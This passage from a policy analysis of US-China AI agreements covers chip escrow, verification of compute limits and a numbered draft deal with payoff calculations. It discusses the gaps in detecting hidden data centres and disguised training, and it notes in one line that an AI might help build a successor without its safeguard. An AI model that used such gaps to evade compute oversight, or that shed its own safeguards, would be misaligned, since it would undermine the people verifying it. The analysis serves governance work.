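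A deposit held by a third party, or escrow, penalizes the leader more directly for breaking the agreement. In the running example, the deposit would have to be worth 150 next year to protect a permanent 60/40 split, but only 15 to protect a 73.5/26.5 split. Patell and Guest raise three difficulties. If the leader gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its word the next day. A deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible. And a leader with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force.

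They suggest that the deposit could be AI chips in a country the leader doesn't control. The leader could use the chips remotely for as long as it kept its promises, so it would never need them back. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. The AI Futures Project's Plan A similarly puts new data centres where the other side can destroy them. Chips also hold their value better than cash if AI makes everyone richer, though newer chips will gradually make them obsolete.

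The strongest measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the option of abuse. For example, a leader might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons or that refuse to help attack another country. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. An AI system might also invent something harmless in itself that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the safeguard.

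Weapons could have built-in limits too. A missile would need only location data to disable itself over a rival's territory, but a weapon that fires only in response to an attack would have to detect one, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. Another mechanism, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy some of an attacker's own assets on evidence of a first strike, though a false alarm could disarm an innocent country. Patell and Guest consider such mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

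### What the parties can check today

Terms that remove the reward for stalling are mostly easy to verify. If they use a past reference date or a fixed schedule, the lagging party only has to check that the payments arrive. If its share is a percentage of the leader's AI income, it also needs audited accounts. A secretly built data centre cannot change shares that are already fixed, but it matters much more under an agreement that limits development.

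In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verifying such limits into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring declared ones and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could track new chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. Inspectors can also monitor declared chips, since they can stay on site and switch off anything they cannot check.

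Hidden chips are the weakest point in verification. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can usually find sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. If a state hides its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected.

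Such a site could seriously undermine a strict limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, while 16 chips would need about five years.

Monitoring is also less advanced than some proposals assume. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. The paper cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so an agreement signed now could not rely on them before about 2032. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them.

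Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same concern about programs that scan AI use for banned research.

Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence. Even a state could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one by one. A more serious risk is a hidden flaw added to every chip during design or production, which China would have good reason to worry about with American chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a way around this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust.

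| Term | What the parties must check | What is available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past reference date, fixed schedule | Payments | Banks and auditors |
| Adjustment to measured strength | Capability and income | Private tests and company accounts, if both sides accept the tester |
| Cloud access | Who uses it and for what | Providers' records, which work best with honest customers |
| Chip shipments, chips in escrow | Where the chips are | Location checks and physical inspection |
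| Limits on training | How declared chips are used, and whether others are hidden | Inspectors on site, with weak detection of smaller hidden sites |
| AI systems that cannot be abused | Every advanced system and its successors | Nothing adequate |

Verifying chip location may be the best place to start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes measuring how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers, which shows the farthest it could be from them. An inspector could also demand at short notice that a buyer send back randomly chosen chips. Export authorities don't use these methods yet but could introduce them with existing technology, and the experience would help with later agreements.

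If the parties don't trust the monitoring, they can use cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions letting the other side see everything that runs on a chip, or switching chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. Idle chips earn nothing, and in the running example an agreement yields only 30 more than the two fallbacks from next year on, so verification that cost 30 a year would leave nothing to share.

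In November 2026, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), which draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together.

### A draft agreement

The following terms combine the devices that need the least trust:

1. The leader gets 60 this year and 75 in each later year. These are calendar years, so signing late does not change the figures.
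2. If the measured fallbacks differ from the forecast, half of the difference passes into that year's shares.
3. The lagging party first receives money and cloud access. Technology follows on fixed dates, if it adds at least as much to the yearly total as it takes off the leader's advantage.
4. Both sides declare their large computing clusters and accept location checks. Neither has to slow down.
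5. The leader keeps chips worth 25 in a third country and loses them if it tries to reopen the shares.

The leader gets 735 by signing now and 715 by waiting a year, or 685 if both sides would race during the delay. The draft fails if the leader expects its fallback to rise above about 69 next year instead of 60, because it would then do better by waiting for a new negotiation. Without the adjustment clause, that threshold would be about 64.

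The deposit offsets what the leader could gain by reopening the deal after a surprise. If the leader's fallback rose to 70 after signing, a new negotiation would give it 80 a year, compared with 77.5 under the draft. Reopening the deal would gain it 25 in total, but it would lose chips worth the same amount. A lead that failed to grow would be a harder case, because the lagging party would receive 32.5 when it could hope for 40, and it has no deposit to lose.

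Neither side gains by racing to improve its fallback through a crash programme that costs 30, because an extra 10 on the fallback is worth only 22.5. The programme becomes worthwhile if a party sees more than a one-in-three chance that the whole deal will be reopened next year. With fixed shares and no adjustment clause, that chance could be as high as two in three before racing became worthwhile. The clause makes the deal fairer if the forecast is wrong, but it also means that less distrust is enough to make racing worthwhile. Programmes that cost less than 22.5 would go ahead in any case, though the declarations would at least make the large ones visible.

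The lagging party gets 265 under the draft, but it might expect more from an attack. If it had a 32% chance of seizing everything and a fight would destroy a fifth of the value, it could expect 256 by force. It would then accept the draft, but it would attack a leader that stalled, because stalling leaves it with only 245. If its chance of winning were 50%, the draft would prevent an attack only if a fight would destroy at least 47% of the value. Otherwise the leader would have to offer more.

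Sabotage that merely delayed the leader for a year would be worth less than 7 to the lagging party, because its share would reflect only half of the change, and only for that year.

The draft is weakest when the lagging party fears that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader took everything next year, the lagging party would get 40 now and nothing later. If it could expect 200 from fighting today, it would attack if it saw more than about a 29% chance that the leader would gain such an advantage and use it to take everything. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that AI can provide the advantage, and a 75% chance that the leader will get it first. The draft then prevents an attack only if the lagging party puts the chance of abuse below about 51%. Public pledges and oversight by the leader's legislature might lower its estimate enough if it is merely unsure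 of the leader's intentions. A deposit of 25 would not deter abuse, because a leader able to seize everything would gain 250.
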